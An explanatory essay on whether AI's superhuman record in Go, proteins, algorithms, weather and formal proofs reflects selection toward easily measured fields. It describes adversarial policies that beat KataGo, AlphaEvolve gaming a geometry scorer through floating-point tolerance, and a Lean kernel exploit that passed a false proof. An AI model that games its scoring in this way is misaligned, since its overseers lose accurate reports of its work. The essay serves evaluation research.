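# Selection effects in the record of superhuman AI systems that were measured well

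## What does the record consist of, and why might selection matter?

Over the past decade AI systems have overtaken the strongest people, or the strongest earlier methods, in board games, protein structure prediction, algorithm discovery, weather forecasting and mathematics. In each field outsiders could check the result for themselves. This record matters to AI safety because it bears on evaluation, which means finding out how good a system or its output is. If people could establish that a program plays Go better than any of them, perhaps they can also judge systems that outdo them at running a company or advising a government.

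The main doubt about that inference is that the record may reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases one sees were filtered in a way related to the question one is asking. Developers may have worked on Go and proteins partly because success there was easy to score, and the public may have recognised the successes for the same reason. If so, the record would be strong evidence about fields with clear scores and much weaker evidence about the others.

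### The main entries

The usual starting point is March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in Seoul. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2016), described Lee as the top player of the past decade. In chess, Deep Blue had already beaten the human world champion in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself with no knowledge beyond the rules. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

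The scientific entries begin with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. For fifty years biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, recounts that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes to within the width of an atom in 2020 at CASP, a prediction contest held every two years. He also lists a faster way of multiplying matrices (2022) and a leading weather model (2023). Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, adds AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves algorithms. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, it matched the best available solution in 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent.

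Mathematical proof is the newest entry. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold-medal level in 2025, but that is the level of very good school students. When Kohli's essay appeared in early 2026, AI had not yet solved any of the field's grand-challenge problems. De Toffoli and Duede describe what followed in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics.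 It Will Change Everything*.

| Field | System and year | Comparator | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | Results of five games |
| Chess | AlphaZero, 2017 | Stockfish, a champion program | Results of 100 games |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Rival prediction programs at CASP | Closeness to structures that laboratories had worked out |
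| Algorithm discovery | DeepMind's matrix multiplication system, 2022; AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Best solutions in the literature | Automatic scoring of each solution |
| Weather | Google DeepMind's GraphCast, 2023 | Physics-based forecasts | Records of the weather that occurred |
| Mathematical proof | OpenAI's system (Navier–Stokes) and Claude (Riemann hypothesis), 2026 | None, since nobody had a proof | Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step |

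### What "superhuman" means in each field

Only the Go row fits the everyday idea of a machine that beats the best person in the world. AlphaZero was called superhuman indirectly, because it beat a program from a family that had been stronger than human champions for about twenty years. For proteins, comparison with a person makes little sense, because nobody can read a chain of amino acids and draw the fold. People can determine a structure in the laboratory, which by Kohli's account may take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold 2 surpassed the other prediction programs but not the laboratories, whose results supplied the correct answers for the contest. Machine-learning weather models are compared not with human forecasters but with physics-based forecasts, in which a supercomputer simulates the atmosphere. For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is in effect with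 the whole profession, which had been working on it since 1859.

To cover every row, the definition must therefore count a system as superhuman if it does better than the best human experts or, where no human does the task unaided, better than the best earlier method. The human or method used for comparison is the baseline, and whether a system qualifies depends heavily on it. The first AlphaFold had a weak baseline. It beat every rival program in 2018, yet Kohli, who helped lead the work, concedes that it was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful.

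Ground truth is the fact against which people check an answer, such as a game's result or a structure that a laboratory has determined. A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about. CASP's accuracy score is a proxy for how useful a predicted structure is to biologists, and it is a good guide to that only above a certain level. Hassabis says predictions become useful to experimentalists when their average error is less than one ångström, roughly the width of an atom.

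Mathematics has a proxy problem too, though an unusual one. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as computer code. Romero reports that an attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". De Toffoli and Duede object that people ought to be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. The computer check directly settles whether the hypothesis is true. It becomes a proxy only when someone treats it as a sign that mathematicians have learned why it is true.

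In some fields, verifying a solution (checking whether it is correct or good) is far easier than generating one. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code long, and volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged an independent checker that accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

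Checking a proof does not establish who deserves credit for it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem hours before OpenAI announced its result. He had made this progress with Alpöge, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun. A dispute followed over how much of the achievement belonged to people and how much to AI. Lean cannot settle that dispute, so it can be harder to verify that an AI surpassed humans than that its proof is correct.

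Some fields allow this kind of easy checking more than others. In a measurable domain, any competent outsider can score an attempt easily, repeatedly and with little dispute. Hard-to-check tasks, such as writing a twenty-year plan for a country's pension system, have no quick, agreed and accurate check of the output.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

During the last game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the expert commentators went back and forth about who was ahead almost until the end. One of them said afterwards that it was difficult to tell when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind. Lee's resignation after 280 moves settled the result. People who could not reliably judge the moves could still judge how good the player was, because Go has rules that decide who wins. The Riemann proof is a starker example, since nobody has understood it as a whole, yet mathematicians know that it is right.

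Such cases support the claim that people can measure a system that surpasses them. Because this is a claim about what is possible, a single good case is enough to establish it, and selection doesn't undermine it. The result of DeepMind's Go match stands regardless of how DeepMind came to choose Go.

The other claim is that wherever AI surpasses people, people will be able to measure it. This covers every field, including those that nobody has tried and those where attempts have left no clear result. Six successes, or sixty, support it only to the extent that their fields resemble the rest in how easy they are to check. The slogan that evaluation keeps pace with AI, meaning that people can still judge AI work accurately after AI has surpassed them at doing it, can express either claim. An argument that begins with AlphaGo and ends with AI advisers to governments has usually switched from the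 first claim to the second.

### The missing bombers

The standard example of a selection effect comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military examined returning bombers and proposed adding armour where it found the most holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told the officers to armour the places with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back. The military's sample had survivorship bias, a selection effect in which only the successes remain visible.

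In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence that the scene took place. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But the reasoning is authentic. W. Allen Wallis, who ran the group, later wrote that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wallis recalled that Wald had good evidence that hits fell evenly over the planes, and so worked out ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

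The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted Wald's memoranda as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. In an early worked example, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. An inspector who sees only the returning planes would count 102 hits, none of which brought a plane down, and could wrongly conclude that enemy fire is harmless.

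Wald assumed that enemy fire caused all the losses and that every hit left a plane the same chance, q, of staying in the air. He then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. The 32 planes that really returned with one hit would then stand for 32/q planes hit once, the 20 with two hits for 20/q² planes hit twice, and so on. Planes without a hit always return, so these groups must add up to the other 80 planes:

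32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing a plane down. This implies that about 12 of the 20 lost planes, which nobody had inspected, went down on the first hit.

### The same filter on AI's record

A filter of this kind could act on AI at two points, the first of which is the choice of field. A team that wants to train a system and show progress has reason to prefer a problem with a score, and Hassabis lists a clear objective to optimise against as one feature of a problem suited to AI. A few people's choices could matter a great deal, since Google DeepMind built the systems in five of the table's six rows.

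Selection can also happen later, when people try to recognize a system as superhuman. Suppose a system gave better advice on foreign policy than any living diplomat. Governments would follow some of the advice and ignore the rest, and experts would disagree about whether things would have gone worse without it, so the system might never enter the record. A system that only sounded wiser than the diplomats would not enter it either, and there would be no match results to show that its advice was no better than theirs. The record could therefore be missing successes that nobody can confirm as well as failures that nobody can detect, and the failures are more worrying.

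The broader claim could still be true. A field may be missing from the table because it lacks data or money, or because nobody has worked on it yet, and it may turn out to be easy to measure once somebody tries. People also have to build the measures. John Moult started CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 1994, 26 years before AlphaFold 2's results led its organisers to declare the problem solved. Without the contest, protein prediction would look much less measurable today.

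Wald could estimate what had happened to the missing planes because he knew that 400 had taken off and had a defensible assumption about how the hits were distributed. The analogy to AI fails here, because nobody has a comparable count of the fields where teams tried but had no way to show success, or of the fields they avoided because there was no score.

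## How well were games, algorithms and proofs measured?

Board games, algorithms and mathematical proofs have rules that people invented and wrote down completely, unlike proteins and weather. Finding out who won a game of Go doesn't take a laboratory or a satellite, so if measurement works well anywhere in the record, it should work here. It mostly does, but it has failed where people concluded more from a score than the rules had settled.

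### From game results to ratings

Organisers of chess and Go turn the results of many games into ratings, and most rating systems descend from one that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, R. The gap between two players' numbers predicts the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

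If A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so A should take about ten points for every one that B takes. After a game the organisers change A's rating by K × (S − E), where S is A's actual score and K is a constant that they choose. If K is 20, A gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. A rating therefore tends to fall if it is too high and rise if it is too low.

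The formula can also estimate a rating gap from a match result. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish make 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240, but this estimate is rough because they played only five games. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time.

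The results of later programs are much harder to attribute to luck. ELF OpenGo, an open copy of the AlphaZero method, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, which would happen less than once in a million tries if the sides were equal. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, then beat ELF OpenGo. Hardly anyone doubts that KataGo is superhuman, but part of the evidence is indirect, because it beat a program that beat the professionals. This inference holds only if strength is a single quantity, so that a player who beats a second player will also beat anyone the second player beats. Elo's formula makes the same assumption by giving each player one number.

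### The weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. The attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only from its own side of those games, so that it would find KataGo's weaknesses and not copy its style. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not look inside it. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

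The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after using 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed, which ended the game. Under the literal scoring rules for computer Go, which KataGo's developers had trained it to use, the stray stones cost KataGo its points there. The researchers closed this loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

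The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a more serious weakness, which does not depend on a quirk of scoring. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

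More look-ahead helps KataGo resist the ring attack, but the attack still wins most games. Programmers measure look-ahead in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. By a later estimate, KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The ring attack won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at ten million, a setting at which one move can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

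No single Elo rating fits the attacker's results against both KataGo and people. Its results against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but amateurs beat it easily, which would put it below club players.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it unaided on a public Go server, winning more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. So KataGo is better than the best humans at ordinary Go, but a person who knows this one odd strategy can beat it almost every time.

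KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after the researchers trained it a little further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more defences. The first was to give KataGo much more of this practice, and the second was to run nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. The third was to build a new Go program from scratch around a vision transformer, because they suspected that KataGo's type of neural network was at fault. Each defence stopped the attacks used in its training but lost to a newly trained attacker.

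| Program under attack | Defence | Best new attacker's wins | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% at 4,096 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included the latest attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
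| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |
| New transformer-based program | Different type of network | 78% at 65,536 visits | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the nine-round defender's training compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, almost every successful attack was a variant of the ring, which human players quickly learn to counter.

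A rating averages over the opponents a player happens to meet. From 2019 KataGo met enthusiasts, professionals and other programs, all of them trying to play good Go, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Its rating accurately measured how often it beats strong players, but not whether an opponent built with few resources could beat it reliably, which is what matters for a system with enemies. The methods that produced winning poker programs aim more directly at play that nobody can exploit, but they scale badly to games as large as Go.

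### Counting multiplications

Algorithm discovery comes closer to an ideal measurement, because a solution either works or it doesn't, and the result doesn't depend on an opponent. Matrix multiplication is the best-known case. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, but with more additions.

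Checking such a scheme takes only school algebra. The top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen obtains it by adding two of his seven products, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. When the brackets are multiplied out, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. Doing the same for the other three entries proves the scheme correct, and counting the products gives its score. For larger tables, a computer does the expansion almost instantly.

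Strassen's scheme never relies on a × b being equal to b × a, so its "numbers" can themselves be tables. A 4×4 table is a 2×2 table of 2×2 blocks, and using the scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, the matrix multiplication system in the record, found a scheme with 47, valid in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Its developers had turned the search into a single-player game in which each move uses one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaEvolve later found a scheme with 48 that works for complex numbers, and so for ordinary ones.

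Nobody disputes that these schemes are correct, but it is harder to establish whether they are new. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick that also multiplies two 4×4 tables with 48 multiplications. The trick assumes that a × b = b × a, so it doesn't work on blocks and gives no further gain on larger tables. AlphaEvolve's scheme has no such limit and is therefore an advance on Strassen's. But it is "the first method to need fewer than 49" only among methods that don't assume a × b = b × a. A program can check that a scheme is correct by expanding brackets, but adding this qualification required knowledge of the literature.

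The number of multiplications is also a proxy for speed. It leaves out additions and the time a computer spends moving numbers in memory, so a scheme with fewer multiplications can run slower.

Novelty became a larger issue when the mathematicians Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). A rediscovery can score about the same as a discovery, so people tell them apart by comparing the score with published records. If their search misses a record, they can mistake a rediscovery for a discovery.

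### Scoring programs with holes

AlphaEvolve is also the clearest case of a system that exploited the way it was measured. A language model proposes programs, a scoring program rates their output, and the best of the proposed programs become the starting point for the next round. The mathematicians had to write a scoring program for each problem, and preparing a problem usually took them a few hours at most.

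Terence Tao described a geometry problem that asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers usually store decimals to a limited precision, the first scoring program accepted distances that were equal to within a very small error. AlphaEvolve promptly got an excellent score with a worthless polygon by putting many of the corners so close together that the program could not tell the distances between them apart. Tao's remedy was to score with exact arithmetic, or with bounds that assume the worst wherever a quantity is uncertain. He reported that it took considerable human effort to make a scoring program that could not be exploited in this way.

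The KataGo attacker that won by scattering stray stones did something very similar, and in both cases the written rules differed from the intended ones. Human contestants rarely exploit such differences because they know what the organisers meant, but a program that searches hard for a high score has no reason to avoid them.

### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians have gone furthest in closing the gap, by writing the rules of proof into software. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a user writes the theorem and then its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

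Until recently, the obstacle to checking proofs by computer was translating them into code. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines of code. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. Four days later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result with a Lean version.

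Errors are still possible after a proof passes a formal check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists ways this can happen in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. One is that the code may state the wrong theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem is false if it is written for all natural numbers. Lean will accept this version as a grammatical statement, but never as a proved one. Such mistakes are hard to see in long definitions, and stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

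The code may also prove a different theorem from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result in these cases, but readers can easily take "checked in Lean" to mean that it did.

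Lean code can also differ from the written argument it is meant to formalise. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised it wrongly, and asked for the proof in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. A reader who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that the written proof was sound. They also found an estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper that the Lean code proves only in a weaker form and by a different route. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that a Lean check establishes the theorem, but that the paper still needs referees.

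The Riemann proof does well on all of this. It has no written version that the code could diverge from. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, so neither Claude nor Alpöge chose the wording of what they had to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that all 175,187 modules of the proof compile and that its main theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

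On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and within about eight hours of its release several readers were using AI models to report problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Experts had a certificate for a 17-million-line proof, which nobody had read, before they could be sure of the 940-page one.

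In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and it also passed a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the false proof needed both. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", which no sound system can contain, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of that report.

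Opinions differ on how reassuring it is to have several checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that fooling two current checkers takes two separate bugs at once. Both positions predate the repair that Lean's developers settled on, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and its proof under close human supervision.

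AI systems from the same family wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted it. That would be alarming if con-leche were the only checker to accept the proof, but the official kernel and several checkers by other authors accepted it too.

### Why the flaws came to light

These cases could suggest that there is little hope of measuring AI systems well in fields with vague goals, since measurement failed even where the goals were clear. Go has very simple rules, but an amateur could exploit a weakness in its best program. Lean, which is built to check proofs with certainty, accepted invalid ones for three days.

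But these flaws are all common knowledge because there was a ground truth to expose them. KataGo's defeats appear in game records that anyone can replay, so nobody can argue that it really won. Anyone could see that Gopinathan's proof of "False" was a bad sign. Tao could see that the polygon was a cheat because equal distances have an exact meaning that does not depend on the scoring program. A twenty-year pension plan can't be replayed and checked in this way.

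I see no reason to doubt this reply as far as it goes, but people can use a ground truth to settle a dispute only after someone has raised it.

KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for about three years of heavy public use, until researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the spate of bugs in proof checkers came in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. In Go, proof checking and the case of Masullo's draft, AI did much of the searching, and fixed rules determined whether it had found anything. This helps evaluation in fields with fixed rules, but it has no obvious counterpart elsewhere.

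### A checked theorem with an unchecked meaning

Fixed rules soon stop applying in cryptography, even though the field is close to pure mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hard problems about lattices underlie the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and AI models wrote machine-checked proofs of them, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The main result was a new quantum attack on a family of problems that includes the kind behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

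The checked proofs did not settle whether the standards were still safe, which was what banks and governments cared about. Anthropic had shared the papers two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, which published its verdict in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The theorem concerns how the number of steps in the attack grows as the lattices grow. For lattices built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, the attack takes at most about n^(c × log n) steps for some constant c. This number grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

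Whether the attack is practical depends on c. The standards use n = 256, and with logarithms to base 2 the formula gives 2^(64c) steps. If c were 1, that would be 2^64 steps, which an ordinary supercomputer can do in under a minute. If c were 16, it would be 2^1024, which no machine will ever perform. The theorem is consistent with both values. The panel, which used AI models to help with its estimate, concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but they are still hopelessly slow.

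The new attack gains its advantage as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add security by using more components. So the theorem describes a method of scaling that nobody uses for these standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also judged that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography.

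All this is expert judgement informed by calculation, and part of it is a forecast. The panel expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will extend to the real standards. No check could settle that, because a system is secure only if no attacker will ever find a feasible way to break it. KataGo's rating could not support a claim about every possible opponent either. Cryptographers gain confidence in a system mainly from years of failed attempts to break it, but such attempts are seldom published. The panel therefore asked AI laboratories to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break, and how much effort they had put into each.

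## How well were protein structure and weather measured?

Protein folding and weather follow natural laws rather than rules people wrote. To grade a prediction in these fields, people must first measure the real outcome, with X-rays or thermometers for example, and then choose how to compare the prediction with it, and either step can go wrong.

### A contest with sealed answers

In the early 1990s several groups seemed close to predicting protein shapes, but their methods disappointed in practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew.

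CASP, which began in 1994, prevents research groups from fitting their protein structure models to known answers. The organisers collect amino-acid chains whose structures laboratories have not yet released, or in some cases have not finished working out, and publish only the chains. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. The assessors know each group only by a number, so they can't favour a famous one.

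The early rounds went badly. In 1994, predictions were close to random for proteins that had no similar protein in the archives to copy from. After the second round the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

Since the third round the organisers have used a score called GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". Biologists call each link in a protein chain a residue. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each residue lies from its true position. It then finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place and averages the four percentages:

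GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a chain has ten residues, and the prediction misplaces them by 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3, 6 and 12 ångströms. Five residues are within 1 ångström, seven within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8, so the GDT_TS score is (50 + 70 + 80 + 90)/4 = 72.5. If the last residue, a loose end, were 30 ångströms out, the score would still be 72.5. The more familiar root-mean-square deviation, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, would rise from 4.4 to 9.8 ångströms. GDT_TS therefore separates a model that is right in most places from one that is wrong everywhere, which the root-mean-square deviation does poorly.

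Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 means the predicted structure is largely random, and around 50 means its overall shape is right. Above 80 the details are increasingly correct, and above 95 the prediction is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data.

### AlphaFold 2 and the protein nobody had solved

The best scores barely changed between the fifth round in 2002 and the twelfth in 2016. They rose in 2018, when several groups used deep learning to estimate the distances between residues. The original AlphaFold ranked first that year but produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best models from any other group scored below 60.

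The assessors, who included Lupas and several co-authors, did not know whose predictions these were, and some were suspicious. Nick Grishin, another assessor, remarked that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had a good test. For almost a decade, it had been unable to work out the structure of a protein from a single-celled organism using its X-ray measurements. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, and the calculation needs both. A sufficiently accurate guess at the structure can supply the missing information about the peaks.

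The laboratory entered the protein as a target. The researchers solved the structure easily with AlphaFold 2's models. The other groups' models had the right general shape but too many local errors to be a good starting point.

No one could have leaked the answer, because no one had it. The test also bears on whether GDT_TS is a good proxy. AlphaFold 2 scored around 80 on this protein and the next best groups around 55, and only AlphaFold 2's model let biologists finish a stalled experiment.

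In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2024 round, in which 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Accuracy on single proteins had barely changed since 2022, and they think this is because most predictions already match the laboratory structures as closely as laboratory error allows. For three targets, one assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the laboratory structures. A contest like this can show that programs have caught up with the laboratories, but it has trouble showing which of two programs is better once both have, because the laboratory structures used to score them are no more precise than the predictions.

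### What GDT_TS leaves out

GDT_TS depends on the position of one carbon atom per residue. As long as those atoms are in place, overlaps among the other atoms don't lower the score, even though they are physically impossible. Assessors need separate checks to catch them.

The score also compares one prediction with one structure, though many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and parts of some have no settled shape. Most proteins work by binding to something else. Lupas and colleagues accepted in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 could deduce the structure of most proteins from their amino acid chains, provided that the protein folds and the program has databases to draw on. They said it could not predict movement or binding partners.

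CASP's organisers have added categories for several of these missing qualities, with much weaker results.

| What groups had to predict in 2024 | How well they did, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as close to the laboratory structure as laboratory error allows, for most targets |
| Several proteins joined together | Average score for contacts between the parts around 0.8 out of 1; antibodies bound to their targets remained hard |
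| Small molecules bound to proteins | Median error of AlphaFold 3 just over 1 ångström, with many bad misses |
| How tightly small molecules bind | Predicted rankings only loosely related to the measured ones |
| RNA, a molecule related to DNA | Very poor when no similar structure was known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | One accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape, among ten targets |

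AlphaFold 3, which became available during the 2024 round, predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules. It was modestly better than AlphaFold 2 on single proteins and complexes, and it comfortably beat every participating group on small molecules, which matter most for drug design. Specialists in computation usually count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success, and AlphaFold 3 did well by that standard. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would satisfy a chemist deciding which compound to make next. They suggest a threshold of 1 ångström, which about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met.

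Drug designers also need to know how tightly a molecule binds. The assessors scored predictions of this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of molecules ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The result was 0.42, so groups ordered about 71 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the laboratory structures of the bound molecules. Structure is therefore a poor proxy for binding strength, at least with present methods, and even a perfect score on structure, the part of the problem that CASP measures best, would not have improved the binding predictions.

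*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of the targets made of several chains were very difficult, especially antibodies paired with the molecules they bind, and that each group got only about a quarter of these difficult targets right. AlphaFold relies on evolutionary records, in which two residues that have tended to mutate together over millions of years probably touch. Antibodies are harder to predict because an antibody and the virus it attacks have no such shared history.

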